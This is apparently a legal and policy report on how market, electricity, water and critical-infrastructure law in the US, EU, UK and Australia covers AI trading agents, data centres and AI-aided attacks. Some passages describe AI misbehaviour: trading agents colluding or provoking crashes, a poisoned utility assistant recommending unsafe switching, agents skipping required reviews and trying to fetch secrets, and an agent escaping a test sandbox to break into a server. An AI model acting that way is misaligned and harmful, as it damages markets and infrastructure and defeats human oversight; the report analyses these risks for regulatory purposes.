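Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper disclaims any "agreement, communication, or intent". Antitrust law supports Brown's use of the word, although other investors lose the same money whether or not the conduct legally counts as collusion. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and courts have long held that rivals who merely watch and match each other have not formed one. EU competition law also covers "concerted practices", but it still lets rivals adapt independently to what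 they observe.

Market-abuse law does little to fill this gap, even in Europe. A trader who holds back sends no obviously false signal, because nobody has to trade on everything they know. Authorities would have a better case against a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which rival firms buy the same agent from one supplier, each knowing that the others have it and expecting it to keep the firms from competing with each other. It would not be enough that the firms' agents were built on the same model.

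Dou and colleagues present their result as a proof of concept. Both programs used the same algorithm and settings, and needed millions of rounds to learn. Agents built on language models do not normally learn this way, although they might infer the advantage of restraint from text they have processed.

### Knight Capital and the Market Access Rule

The most useful American rule for an agent that trades out of control applies to the broker. Under the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in 2010, a broker with access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to manage the risks. The controls must address mistaken orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The SEC does not have to prove that the broker intended any harm.

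The first case under the rule concerned Knight Capital, a large trading firm. According to the SEC (2013), Knight had left an unused function in its order-routing software, and a 2005 code change had made that function defective. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly. When the market opened on August 1, some customer orders triggered the old function, which could not recognise when it had filled an order.

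In 45 minutes, Knight's software sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. Knight traded over 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million.

Knight had no adequate control immediately before orders reached the exchange, such as a comparison of the orders leaving its software with those customers had placed. It also had not linked its automated limits to the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, and nobody acted on them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of its loss, without admitting or denying the findings. The loss left Knight needing a rescue by investors within days, and the firm merged with a rival the following year.

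The same controls would work on an AI agent. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy 500 shares, and the agent misreads the confirmation and repeats the order every second. A check against the original instruction would stop the second order, and a capital limit would eventually stop the rest. The broker would need both controls whether the fault was in old code or in a new model. Robinhood's terms may make the customer bear the loss, but they cannot release a broker from the rule. (If a retail broker passes orders to another firm, the duty falls on the firm that sends them to the exchange.)

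The Market Access Rule would do much less about WhiteStone, because an insider trade of ordinary size and price would pass all of these checks.

### Testing, and a way to cancel every order

EU law has more detailed testing requirements. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), the EU's main markets directive, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders. This definition covers an agent that chooses an order's price or timing. Under a set of rules known as RTS 6, an investment firm must test a trading algorithm before using it and before any substantial update. It must also monitor its own trading for signs of manipulation and be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. None of these duties depends on intent. Retesting may be difficult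 for a firm that rents a model, because the supplier could change the model without telling the firm.

Switching off an agent does not necessarily cancel its orders, and other traders can still accept any that remain in the market. Robinhood provides an off switch, but its *Put institutional power to work* warns that AI-driven strategies may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 15 academic designs for trading agents and found that none described a way to halt trading without first running the model. Seven of the designs had published code, none of which enforced a position limit outside the model. Wang and Saxena report that builders copy these designs, though a bank would probably not use an academic prototype unchanged.

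In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, published guidance on algorithmic trading that briefly addresses AI (ESMA, 2026). MiFID II and RTS 6 do not mention AI, but ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments, according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*.

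Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* reports that the guidance also covers hard and soft blocks, and draws on a review that followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets. A hard block rejects an order outright, while a trader can override a soft one. The crash began when a Citigroup trader in London entered a far larger order than intended and dismissed the warnings. A soft block offers little protection if an AI agent can also dismiss warnings, so firms should allow only people to override soft blocks.

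In the US, FINRA named AI agents as a new risk area in its 2026 supervisory report, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. It recommended that brokers track what agents do and decide where a human needs to oversee them. Bank supervisors later raised similar points with banks about their own agents. Neither FINRA's report nor ESMA's guidance adds a binding rule for trading agents.

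### Agents that profit from a crash

The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that autonomous trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Controls at individual firms may not prevent this. The Bank also warned that models might collude or manipulate prices without their human managers intending or knowing it. At the time, it did not think autonomous AI trading models were widely used.

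Suppose a firm's trading agent has bet on falling bond prices and learns that a burst of selling forces indebted funds to sell too. Each of its sell orders is genuine and within the firm's limits. An American regulator would have to prove that a person meant to manipulate the price, or was at least reckless. A European regulator could argue that the agent pushed the price to an artificial level, but the firm would answer that heavy selling normally lowers prices.

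British regulators can also hold a senior manager responsible for a breach in that manager's area if the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. They would still have to show that the firm had broken a rule.

Similar agents could also make a crash worse without intending to. In a simulation by Wang and Saxena, one fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents. In another test, 400 agents that sold when prices fell nearly doubled the size of a crash like the one in 2010. The Bank of England was studying this kind of herding in April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Market-abuse law does not prohibit 400 firms from reacting independently to the same false headline, although whoever planted it may have committed fraud. Exchanges can still pause trading when prices move too far, whatever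 caused the selling.

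## Electricity and water in the United States

Companies that run the high-voltage grid must follow federal security standards or face fines. Larger water systems must assess their own risks, but no federal standard sets how secure their computers must be. The difference comes from the statutes. Congress included cybersecurity in the law on grid reliability in 2005. For water, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried in 2023 to interpret older inspection rules as covering cybersecurity, but dropped the effort when states sued.

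US electricity and water laws both deal with attacks on utilities, whether or not the attacker uses a model such as Mythos. Electricity law is also relevant to the data centres that train and run frontier models, because they now draw enough power to disturb the grid.

### How a grid standard becomes law

Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act two years after a blackout that cut power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada. It divides the work between an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and a regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The process in U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation § 824o* has five steps:

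1. NERC writes a standard, which companies in the industry vote on, and files it with FERC.
2. FERC approves it if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise.
3. If FERC objects to any part, it sends the standard back. It cannot rewrite the text, but it can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular matter.
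4. An approved standard binds all "users, owners and operators" of the bulk-power system, which is roughly the large power plants and high-voltage lines.
5. NERC can fine a company that breaks the standard, after notice and a chance for a hearing. FERC can review the fine or bring its own case.

Fines can exceed $1.5 million a day for each violation. In 2019 one utility accepted a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of the security standards.

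The Federal Power Act expressly includes "cybersecurity protection" in its definition of a reliability standard, so FERC does not need the deference that courts gave to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes before *Loper Bright*. It could order NERC to write a standard on AI-aided attacks before any such attack happens.

The weakness of this process is that it is slow. In January 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write a standard on detecting intruders who are already inside a utility's network. FERC approved the result in June 2025, and utilities do not have to comply before late 2028.

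### What the security standards require

NERC's security rules are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. Utilities sort their computer systems by the harm that their loss or misuse could do to the grid, and the detailed rules apply mainly to the high and medium categories. Four standards matter most for AI:

| Standard | What the utility must do | Weakness against AI risks |
|---|---|---|
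| CIP-007 | Check for new security patches every 35 days, then install them or write a plan within another 35 | Attackers may need only days |
| CIP-011 | Protect sensitive information about its grid systems | Works only if the utility knows which AI tools its staff use |
| CIP-013 | Assess suppliers' security risks before buying | Does not bind the supplier |
| CIP-015 | Monitor for intruders inside its network | Not yet in force for utilities |

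A utility could take about 70 days to patch a flaw and still comply with CIP-007. If attackers needed two days to exploit the flaw, as in the earlier example of the slow bank, the utility would be exposed for about 68 days. This figure somewhat overstates the danger because utilities keep many control systems off the internet. Unlike the bank's examiner, a NERC auditor has a specific deadline to enforce, but NERC set it before attackers had models like Mythos.

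The rules on suppliers are weaker. CIP-013 requires a utility to have a plan for managing the risks of what it buys, including how suppliers will report security incidents and how the utility will check that software is genuine. The standard does not cover the terms of the contract or whether the supplier keeps to them. An AI company that sells to a utility has no duties under CIP-013.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe an attack that would test these rules. A company that runs transmission lines buys an AI assistant to help staff diagnose faults and plan maintenance. The assistant consults manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. An attacker alters one of those sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks routine. A tired operator accepts it. Other tools reuse the false information, which slows the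 recovery.

CIP-013 would have made the company consider the assistant's supplier beforehand, but only if the assistant was part of a covered system. The standards cover a device if its loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. An assistant that operates switches would clearly meet that test, but one that only advises a person might not. Checks on whether software is genuine could also miss the attack, because the attacker changed a document rather than the program. The scenario is hypothetical, but it does not depend on an unusual mistake by the operator.

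Section 215 also excludes local distribution, the lower-voltage lines that bring electricity to homes and most businesses. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by breaking into three distribution companies. A similar attack in the US could fall largely outside NERC's standards, unless it also affected the high-voltage grid. State regulators oversee most private distribution companies, while towns and cooperatives often run their own. The *Grid Security Issue Brief* from the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, supports renewing federal cybersecurity grants for rural and municipal utilities and urges Congress to hold off on further reporting duties.

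### Emergency orders and AI developers

Congress added section 215A in 2015 to address attacks that develop too quickly for standards to handle. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation § 824o–1*, the President must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. This can be an actual or imminent cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, solar storm or physical attack that seriously affects critical parts of the grid. The Energy Secretary can then order emergency measures without notice or a hearing. An order lasts at most 15 days, and the Secretary can renew it only if the President makes a new written finding.

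The Secretary can send orders to NERC, its regional bodies, and any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure, including the lines that serve designated defence sites. The list doesn't name AI developers. If hackers were using Claude to attack grid control centres, the Secretary might want Anthropic to suspend their accounts. But if Anthropic runs the model on Amazon's computers, it uses the grid only as any office does, so it may not count as a user.

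A developer that draws hundreds of megawatts from a high-voltage line at its own site fits the word "user" much better. The Secretary can order whatever is "necessary in the judgment of the Secretary" to protect the grid, and read literally, that could include suspending accounts. A court would more likely confine the order to the company's use of the grid, such as how much electricity it draws, because otherwise the government's power over a model would depend on who owned the building it ran in.

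Section 215A is also poorly suited to accidents, because a cyber emergency requires a "malicious act". If an agent entered a control system during its developer's own tests without anyone intending it, the President probably could not declare an emergency, even if a blackout followed.

### Why a data centre can disturb the grid

Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. Data centres protect their computers by switching to batteries or generators when the voltage drops. In July 2024 a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused several brief dips in voltage, and about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand left the grid almost at once. Operators had not expected the loss. Voltage and frequency rose, and staff had to adjust equipment to bring the voltage down. Customers kept their power, but a larger loss could trip power plants and start a cascade of failures.

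AI training can also make a data centre's electricity demand swing sharply within seconds, because thousands of chips calculate in step and then pause together to exchange results. Scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned in 2025 that such swings can "cause physical damage" to the grid, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*. Operators of these data centres usually do not have to share data about them.

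EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* reports a forecast that peak summer demand will rise by more than 224 gigawatts, much of it because of AI data centres. This increase is about 150 times the demand that disappeared in Virginia.

### NERC's alerts

NERC sent grid companies recommendations in September 2025, and their replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for computational loads such as data centres. On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, the most serious kind, which lists seven "essential actions". NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) tells grid companies, for example, to model how data centres respond to faults and to install recorders that capture what happens. Before a new site opens, grid companies should test it where possible with the voltage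 10 percent above and below normal.

NERC's alert went to the companies that plan and run the grid, not to data centres. Recipients had to answer 33 questions by August, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), but face no penalty for ignoring the actions the alert calls for.

One recommendation is that planners ask what a site is used for, such as training AI models, running finished ones or mining cryptocurrency. Converting a cryptocurrency mine to AI training should prompt a new study. Planners need this information because each use draws power differently. This may be the closest that American electricity regulation comes to addressing AI training, but planners can't tell from a site's use whether a model is dangerous.

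### Must data centres register as grid users?

As of early December 2026, a data centre does not have to register with NERC merely because it uses a lot of electricity, but that is likely to change. In July, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and similar loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC sent FERC a proposal in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*), and FERC still has to rule on it.

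NERC's first draft would have registered sites of 20 megawatts or more connected at 60 kilovolts. In August, NERC narrowed the draft by raising the thresholds and split the new category into owners and operators, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). The version that passed the industry's final vote in October covers sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026).

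The legal basis looks solid. The Act covers "all users" of the bulk-power system, and a company that takes 50 megawatts directly from a high-voltage line is a user on any ordinary reading. NERC's thresholds give the term a limit, which answers the possible objection that it needs one because households use the system too.

A single threshold may still miss the danger NERC worries about, that many sites will react in the same way. Forty data centres of 40 megawatts each could remove 1,600 megawatts of demand at once, more than in the Virginia incident, and none of them would have to register. A lower threshold would cover more of these sites, but also many ordinary data centres that pose little risk alone.

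Texas has moved faster. Its grid operator is introducing "ride-through" rules that require large computing sites to stay connected during brief disturbances, according to *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers* (Bell, 2026).

Registration would put developers that own large data centres directly under federal reliability law. A developer that rents its computers might have no duties, since they would fall on the site's owner and operator. In both cases the law would address only harm to the grid, so a site could train a model that helps people build weapons and still comply fully, as long as its power demand did not endanger the grid.

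### FERC's large-load proceeding

FERC is also deciding how data centres connect to the grid and who pays. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary told it to consider new rules for loads above 20 megawatts, as FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000* explains. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. It issued the order under its power over transmission rates and terms, which is separate from section 215.

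All six operators have filed proposals, and FERC has not yet decided on them. PJM, whose grid stretches from New Jersey to Chicago, expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres (The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026)). PJM wants to study new data centres and new power plants together in a 12-month process. It also filed ride-through rules, citing an incident in its region on July 22.

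Some data centres could connect sooner under PJM's plan if they agreed to use less power on request. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) explains that they would have to show they can cut demand within five minutes. The first failure to do so would suspend the service for 120 days, and the second would end it. Either penalty could cost a developer in the middle of a training run more than most fines.

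Several proposals are also meant to stop households from paying for data centres' connections. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central US, would limit the shared cost of upgrades for each connection to $25 million or $500,000 per megawatt, whichever is less. If a 200-megawatt data centre needed $80 million of upgrades, its owner would pay the remaining $55 million over up to 40 years.

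FERC's authority stops where retail service begins. In October it let PJM start a registry of large loads but rejected PJM's proposal to make large new users arrange their own power or lose supply first in an emergency, because states decide which customers to cut off. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* quotes commissioner David Rosner, who agreed that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers but wanted state regulators to write that rule.

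### What water systems have to do

The US has about 50,000 community water systems, and most are very small. Under the America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, a system that serves more than 3,300 people must assess its risks from natural hazards and malevolent acts. The assessment must cover the security of the system's computers and automated controls. The system must then prepare an emergency response plan within six months and review both documents every five years.

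The system certifies to the EPA that it has done this work but does not submit the assessment. Its plan must include ways to improve cybersecurity, but the Act sets no minimum standard for them and no deadline for carrying them out. About four-fifths of community systems fall below the size threshold, though they serve less than a tenth of the population.

In May 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 had violated basic requirements of the Act. Some had left out parts of the assessment, and some still used default passwords.

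### The 2023 memorandum

The EPA had already tried to use an older power to address computer security. States inspect water systems every few years in sanitary surveys, which examine a system's "equipment" and "operation", among other things. In a March 2023 memorandum, the EPA interpreted those words in the rules to include the computers that control pumps and treatment. State inspectors would have had to check the security of those computers and make water systems fix any serious weakness.

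The EPA's reading made engineering sense, because software now runs much of the equipment that inspectors examine. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued the following month, and two water industry associations joined them. They argued that the EPA had imposed a new duty without the public notice and comment that a binding rule requires. They also argued that Congress had addressed water cybersecurity in 2018 by choosing self-assessment for larger systems, whereas the memorandum would have applied inspections to small systems too.

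A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July 2023, while the case was pending. The EPA withdrew it in October. The court never ruled on whether the EPA had read its rules correctly, so the case sets no precedent on that question.

The EPA lawsuit is still a useful warning to any agency that wants to stretch an old statute to cover AI. The EPA claimed much less than a regulator would if it tried to license models under a 1930s law. It already had the power to require inspections and asked only that inspectors look at one more part of the plant. A formal rule might have met the objection about procedure, but it would have taken a year or more. The objection based on the 2018 Act would have remained, because judges are wary when an agency finds a broad duty in an old statute after Congress has enacted a narrower one. The lawsuit came before *Loper Bright*, and the EPA would have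 less room to interpret the statute now.

About six weeks after the withdrawal, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, through a device that still had its default password. Staff switched to manual operation, and the water remained safe. An inspector following the memorandum would probably have looked for that kind of weakness, but nobody can know whether one would have reached Aliquippa in time.

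Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, the EPA can issue the emergency orders it considers necessary if a planned attack may present an imminent and substantial danger to health and state and local authorities have not acted. Unlike section 215A, this emergency power does not list who may receive an order. The EPA could try to use it on a developer if attackers were using the developer's model against a water system, but that would be a novel claim about a power the agency has mostly used on polluters and water suppliers.

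Some in the water industry would prefer the electricity model. A House bill introduced in 2024 and again in 2025 would create an industry body to write cybersecurity standards for the EPA to approve, much as NERC does for FERC. The bill does not appear to have passed. It would give the EPA the clear authority it lacked in 2023, but small towns would still need money and staff to comply.

### Advice from CISA, and what utilities heard about AI

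The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the federal agency that helps companies defend critical infrastructure, and it mostly advises. It warns of flaws that attackers are using and scans utilities' internet-facing systems free of charge if they ask. Its binding directives apply only to civilian federal agencies. It can subpoena an internet provider to find out who owns a vulnerable device, but it cannot make the owner fix it. (Congress has separately told CISA to require reports of serious incidents.)

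Neither sector appears to have received a binding federal instruction on AI-aided attacks in 2026, or any equivalent of the ECB's deadline for banks. The electricity industry's most urgent AI instructions that year were NERC's seven actions, all of which dealt with AI as a source of electricity demand. Utilities had the existing security standards to follow on attacks.

Water systems serving between 3,301 and 49,999 people had to certify their second round of risk assessments by June 30, 2026, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos. A careful utility would have considered what such a model could do to its controls. But the 2018 Act does not mention AI, and the EPA would not have seen the utility's conclusions.

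In December 2025, CISA and agencies in Australia and other countries published advice on utilities' own use of AI. It recommends that operators ask suppliers what AI their products contain, keep people responsible for safety decisions and be able to run equipment without the AI. These steps would help against the compromised assistant that Thapa and colleagues describe, but only if the utility knew it had one.

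Staff at many utilities may be using AI tools that their employer has not approved. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed managers at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. Staff at 26 of them used unapproved AI tools, and one manager estimated that "close to 80 or 90%" of people did so. The users included administrators with special access to computer systems. The managers reported no major incidents and no unapproved use of agents or of AI in safety-critical work, but they could only report what they had noticed.

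If American utilities are similar, the same lapse would have different consequences in the two sectors. An engineer at a transmission company who pasted a diagram of a control network into a public chatbot could put the company in breach of CIP-011, while an engineer at a water utility who did the same would usually break only the employer's policy, if it had one.

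## Data centres and digital suppliers as regulated infrastructure in Europe and Australia

American electricity law deals with data centres only as large users of power. The EU, the UK and Australia treat some digital services as infrastructure, alongside power stations and waterworks. The EU's law probably already covers developers that sell access to their models over the internet, as cloud providers. A UK bill, in its final stages in late November 2026, would add large data centres to the regulated services and let regulators designate critical suppliers. Australia's act covers fewer developers but gives the government the strongest emergency powers of the three.

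### What NIS2 covers

The EU's second directive on network and information security, NIS2, took effect in January 2023 and covers 18 sectors. It binds companies through national laws, which member states had to pass by October 17, 2024, though most were late. The laws generally apply to companies with at least 50 staff, or with more than €10 million in both turnover and assets.

Three categories in NIS2 could fit a frontier developer. A cloud computing service lets customers remotely access and manage "a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources" on demand. A data centre service houses and runs computers that store, process or move data, although the directive's preamble excludes centres that a company runs only for its own purposes. A managed service provider looks after its customers' technology, on their premises or remotely. The directive also covers companies based outside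 the EU that offer any of these services there, and requires them to appoint a representative in a member state.

### Is a model on the internet a cloud service?

A developer could argue that its customers buy answers rather than computing. Someone who asks ChatGPT to translate a letter does not administer computing resources in the ordinary sense. NIS2 also lists search engines, online marketplaces and social networks separately, which suggests legislators did not regard every website as cloud computing.

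But the preamble lists software as a service among the forms of cloud computing, and applications among the computing resources. Resources are elastic if the provider supplies and releases them as demand changes. They are shareable if many users use the same equipment but the provider processes each user's work separately. Anthropic's programming interface, which lets businesses connect their software to Claude, fits this description well. A business can open an account without speaking to anyone, send ten queries in one hour and ten million in the next, and pay for what it uses. A hosted agent fits even better, because the customer also gets a computer environment in which the agent runs code.

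A developer that sells access to its models through a programming interface is therefore probably a cloud provider, but the answer is less clear for one that offers only a consumer chatbot. No EU court appears to have settled the question. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell both, so they would gain little from the distinction. A developer that only publishes its models for others to download is not a cloud provider, because it provides no computing resources.

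The managed-service category may matter more as agents improve. If a developer sells an agent that patches a customer's servers and changes its network settings, a regulator could argue the developer is administering the customer's systems remotely. The developer would reply that it supplies a tool and the customer runs it, but that argument is weaker if the developer also monitors the agent and decides when it should act.

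### What Article 21 requires

Article 21 of NIS2 requires companies to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to their network and information systems. It lists ten areas, including incident handling, backups, supplier security, fixing software flaws, encryption and access control. A 2024 EU regulation sets out detailed requirements for cloud, data-centre and managed service providers.

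Directors must approve and oversee these measures and take training, and national law must allow authorities to hold them liable for breaches. If a large cloud provider ignores orders to fix its security, authorities can seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from holding a management role. The maximum fine for such a provider must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be at least €1 billion.

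The article applies to the systems a company uses for its own operations as well as those that serve customers. Read literally, it requires a developer that qualifies because it sells an interface to also secure the research network where it trains and tests unreleased agents. The developer would have to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. This is probably the most useful thing NIS2 does about frontier AI, since a thief who copied the weights could remove the developer's safeguards.

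### The UK bill

Arzuaga explains in *A New Cyber Order* (2026) that Britain's current rules, which date from 2018, already cover cloud computing services. A developer selling an interface in the UK therefore faces much the same question as in the EU. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the 2018 rules.

The British rules would cover data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*. The 10-megawatt threshold is important for AI because the rules would cover developers' private training sites in Britain, whereas NIS2 leaves such sites out of its data-centre category. Most frontier training sites are far larger than 10 megawatts, but few are in the UK.

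Regulators could also designate a company as a critical supplier. The company must supply a regulated business, and an incident that disrupted those supplies must be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life in some part of the UK. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that a developer could fall under the bill because an energy company or data centre used its model. This is possible, but only if losing the model would be likely to have that impact. If an energy company used GPT only to draft reports, a GPT failure would not interrupt the power supply. If several energy companies could not balance supply and demand without the model, the regulator would have a good case for designating its developer.

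The bill would also let a minister direct regulated companies to take specific, proportionate steps against cyber threats to national security. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) gives closer monitoring and the separation of high-risk networks as examples. Ministers could keep parts of these directions secret. According to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026), the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked in February 2026 whether Parliament would have some way to scrutinise even the redacted directions; the minister said yes, but Spencer raised it again two weeks later. As introduced, the bill set the maximum fine for serious breaches at £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

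#### A late clause on AI agents

On October 12, 2026, the UK government announced that it would consider using the bill against AI risks, including loss of control over autonomous systems (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the announcement placed no obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). A week later, the government tabled an amendment.

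Smith describes the amendment as giving very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their models, with sanctions for refusal. Jack Miller of the firm HelmGuard, writing after MPs debated the clause in November, describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Both could be right if the clause grants wide powers but only after such an incident. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation will follow, so the clause's practical reach is not yet settled.

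The trigger is weak because, as Miller's *Cyber security* points out, a company cannot lose oversight it never had. Agents at Miller's firm had skipped required reviews and, in one case, tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the firm's defences stopped that attempt and no incident followed. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her.

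The bill was not yet law at the end of November. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were to take up the Commons' changes on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after it passes, much of it will need further regulations and codes of practice. Baker McKenzie (2026) expected it to take full effect by 2028.

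### Australia's power to step in

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers 11 sectors, including data storage or processing. A data centre or cloud system is a critical asset in that sector if its owner or operator uses it mainly to store or process data commercially, and knowingly does so for a government body or another critical infrastructure operator. If the customer is an infrastructure operator, the work must involve "business critical data", such as personal information on at least 20,000 people or the information needed to run the customer's plant.

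The Act doesn't cover assets outside Australia, so if a Sydney water company sends its control manuals to a model that runs in Oregon, the developer has no duties under it. If the model runs on Amazon's machines in Sydney, the duties most naturally fall on Amazon, which owns and operates them. For the duties to fall on the developer, it would have to run its own Australian site for such customers, though the minister can also declare a particular asset critical.

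The company responsible for a critical data asset must maintain a risk programme to identify hazards that could materially affect the asset and reduce them as far as reasonably practicable. The programme covers cyber security, staff, suppliers, and physical and natural hazards, and the company's board must approve an annual report. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues observe that such regimes assume operators know which systems they depend on. But an operator cannot assess the supplier of a chatbot that its engineers use without permission.

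The Act's emergency powers become available when an incident has affected or is likely to affect a critical asset and seriously threatens Australia's stability, defence or national security. The minister must also conclude that no existing regulatory system could deal with it effectively. The government can then go through three steps:

1. It can order a company to hand over information.
2. If the company is unwilling or unable to respond properly, the government can order it to take a specified action or stop doing something. Disobeying can lead to two years in prison.
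3. If an order would not work, it can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, to step in. The agency can access the company's computers, alter or remove software and disconnect machines. The prime minister and the defence minister must first agree.

Since a 2024 amendment, the first two steps have been available for other emergencies as well as cyber incidents. A cyber incident is defined by unauthorised access or interference, with no mention of malice. The American definition of a grid emergency caused by a cyberattack requires a malicious act, so the Australian power is better suited to an AI agent that causes damage nobody intended.

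The three laws treat the same developer differently:

| What the developer does | EU (NIS2) | UK (current rules and bill) | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a model through a programming interface | Probably a cloud provider | Probably a cloud provider | Outside, unless it runs a critical asset in Australia |
| Runs a large data centre only for its own training | Not a data-centre provider | Inside at 10 megawatts | Outside, unless the minister declares it critical |
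| Supplies a model that power companies cannot do without | Customers must manage the risk | Regulators could designate it | Customers must manage the risk |
| Only publishes models for download | Outside | Probably outside | Outside |

(The middle two rows look at each activity separately. A developer that also sells an interface would have duties in the EU because of the first row.)

### A secure data centre that sends out an attack

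All three laws mainly protect the service from attack and outage. A government speaker told Parliament that the British rules exist "to keep lights on" and the taps running, according to the debate text on Westminster Brief. Proposals to widen those rules have used the same idea of harm. Baroness Kidron's amendment, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would have covered a data centre of any size, but only if an incident affecting it was likely to have a significant impact on the country.

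Suppose a developer runs a 50-megawatt data centre with guards, backup power and excellent network security, and tests an unreleased agent there. The agent finds a flaw in a small software company's server, breaks in and copies its customer records. The data centre never goes down, and nobody steals anything from the developer.

If the centre is in Ireland and the developer also sells an interface, NIS2 gives the supervisor some basis to act. Article 21 requires access controls within the developer's own systems and mentions reducing the impact of incidents on "other services". If the agent escaped from a sealed test environment, the supervisor could treat the escape as a security failure even though the developer lost nothing. If the developer had deliberately given the agent an open internet connection, however, the agent would have broken through no barrier on the developer's side, and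 the developer could say that its systems worked as designed. The legal argument against the developer would then be much weaker, even though the victim's loss would be the same.

In Britain, a centre of that size would fall under the bill, but the centre's ordinary duties would concern the security and continuity of its own service. The late clause on AI agents would fit better. Investigators could use it to find out what happened, but only if they could show a loss of oversight or control and the clause covers an attack on an unregulated victim.

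The Australian government would probably have no power to act, because a small software company is not critical infrastructure. It might have that power if the agent had instead attacked a large hospital and the damage threatened the country's stability. The emergency powers extend to other assets in the covered sectors as well as the one under attack, so the government could try to order the data centre's operator to shut the agent down. It would first have to establish that the site belonged to the data storage or processing sector, which a developer training models for itself would dispute.

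The gap is wider if the developer rents its data-centre space. The data-centre company then controls physical access, power and cooling, but may have no way of seeing what a tenant's AI agent does. It could therefore comply with every duty above while the attack continued.

Victims and prosecutors have to rely on other laws. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) summarises the allegations that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that its statements about safety were misleading. Neither claim depends on whether OpenAI's own service was secure.

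### Should frontier AI be a critical sector?

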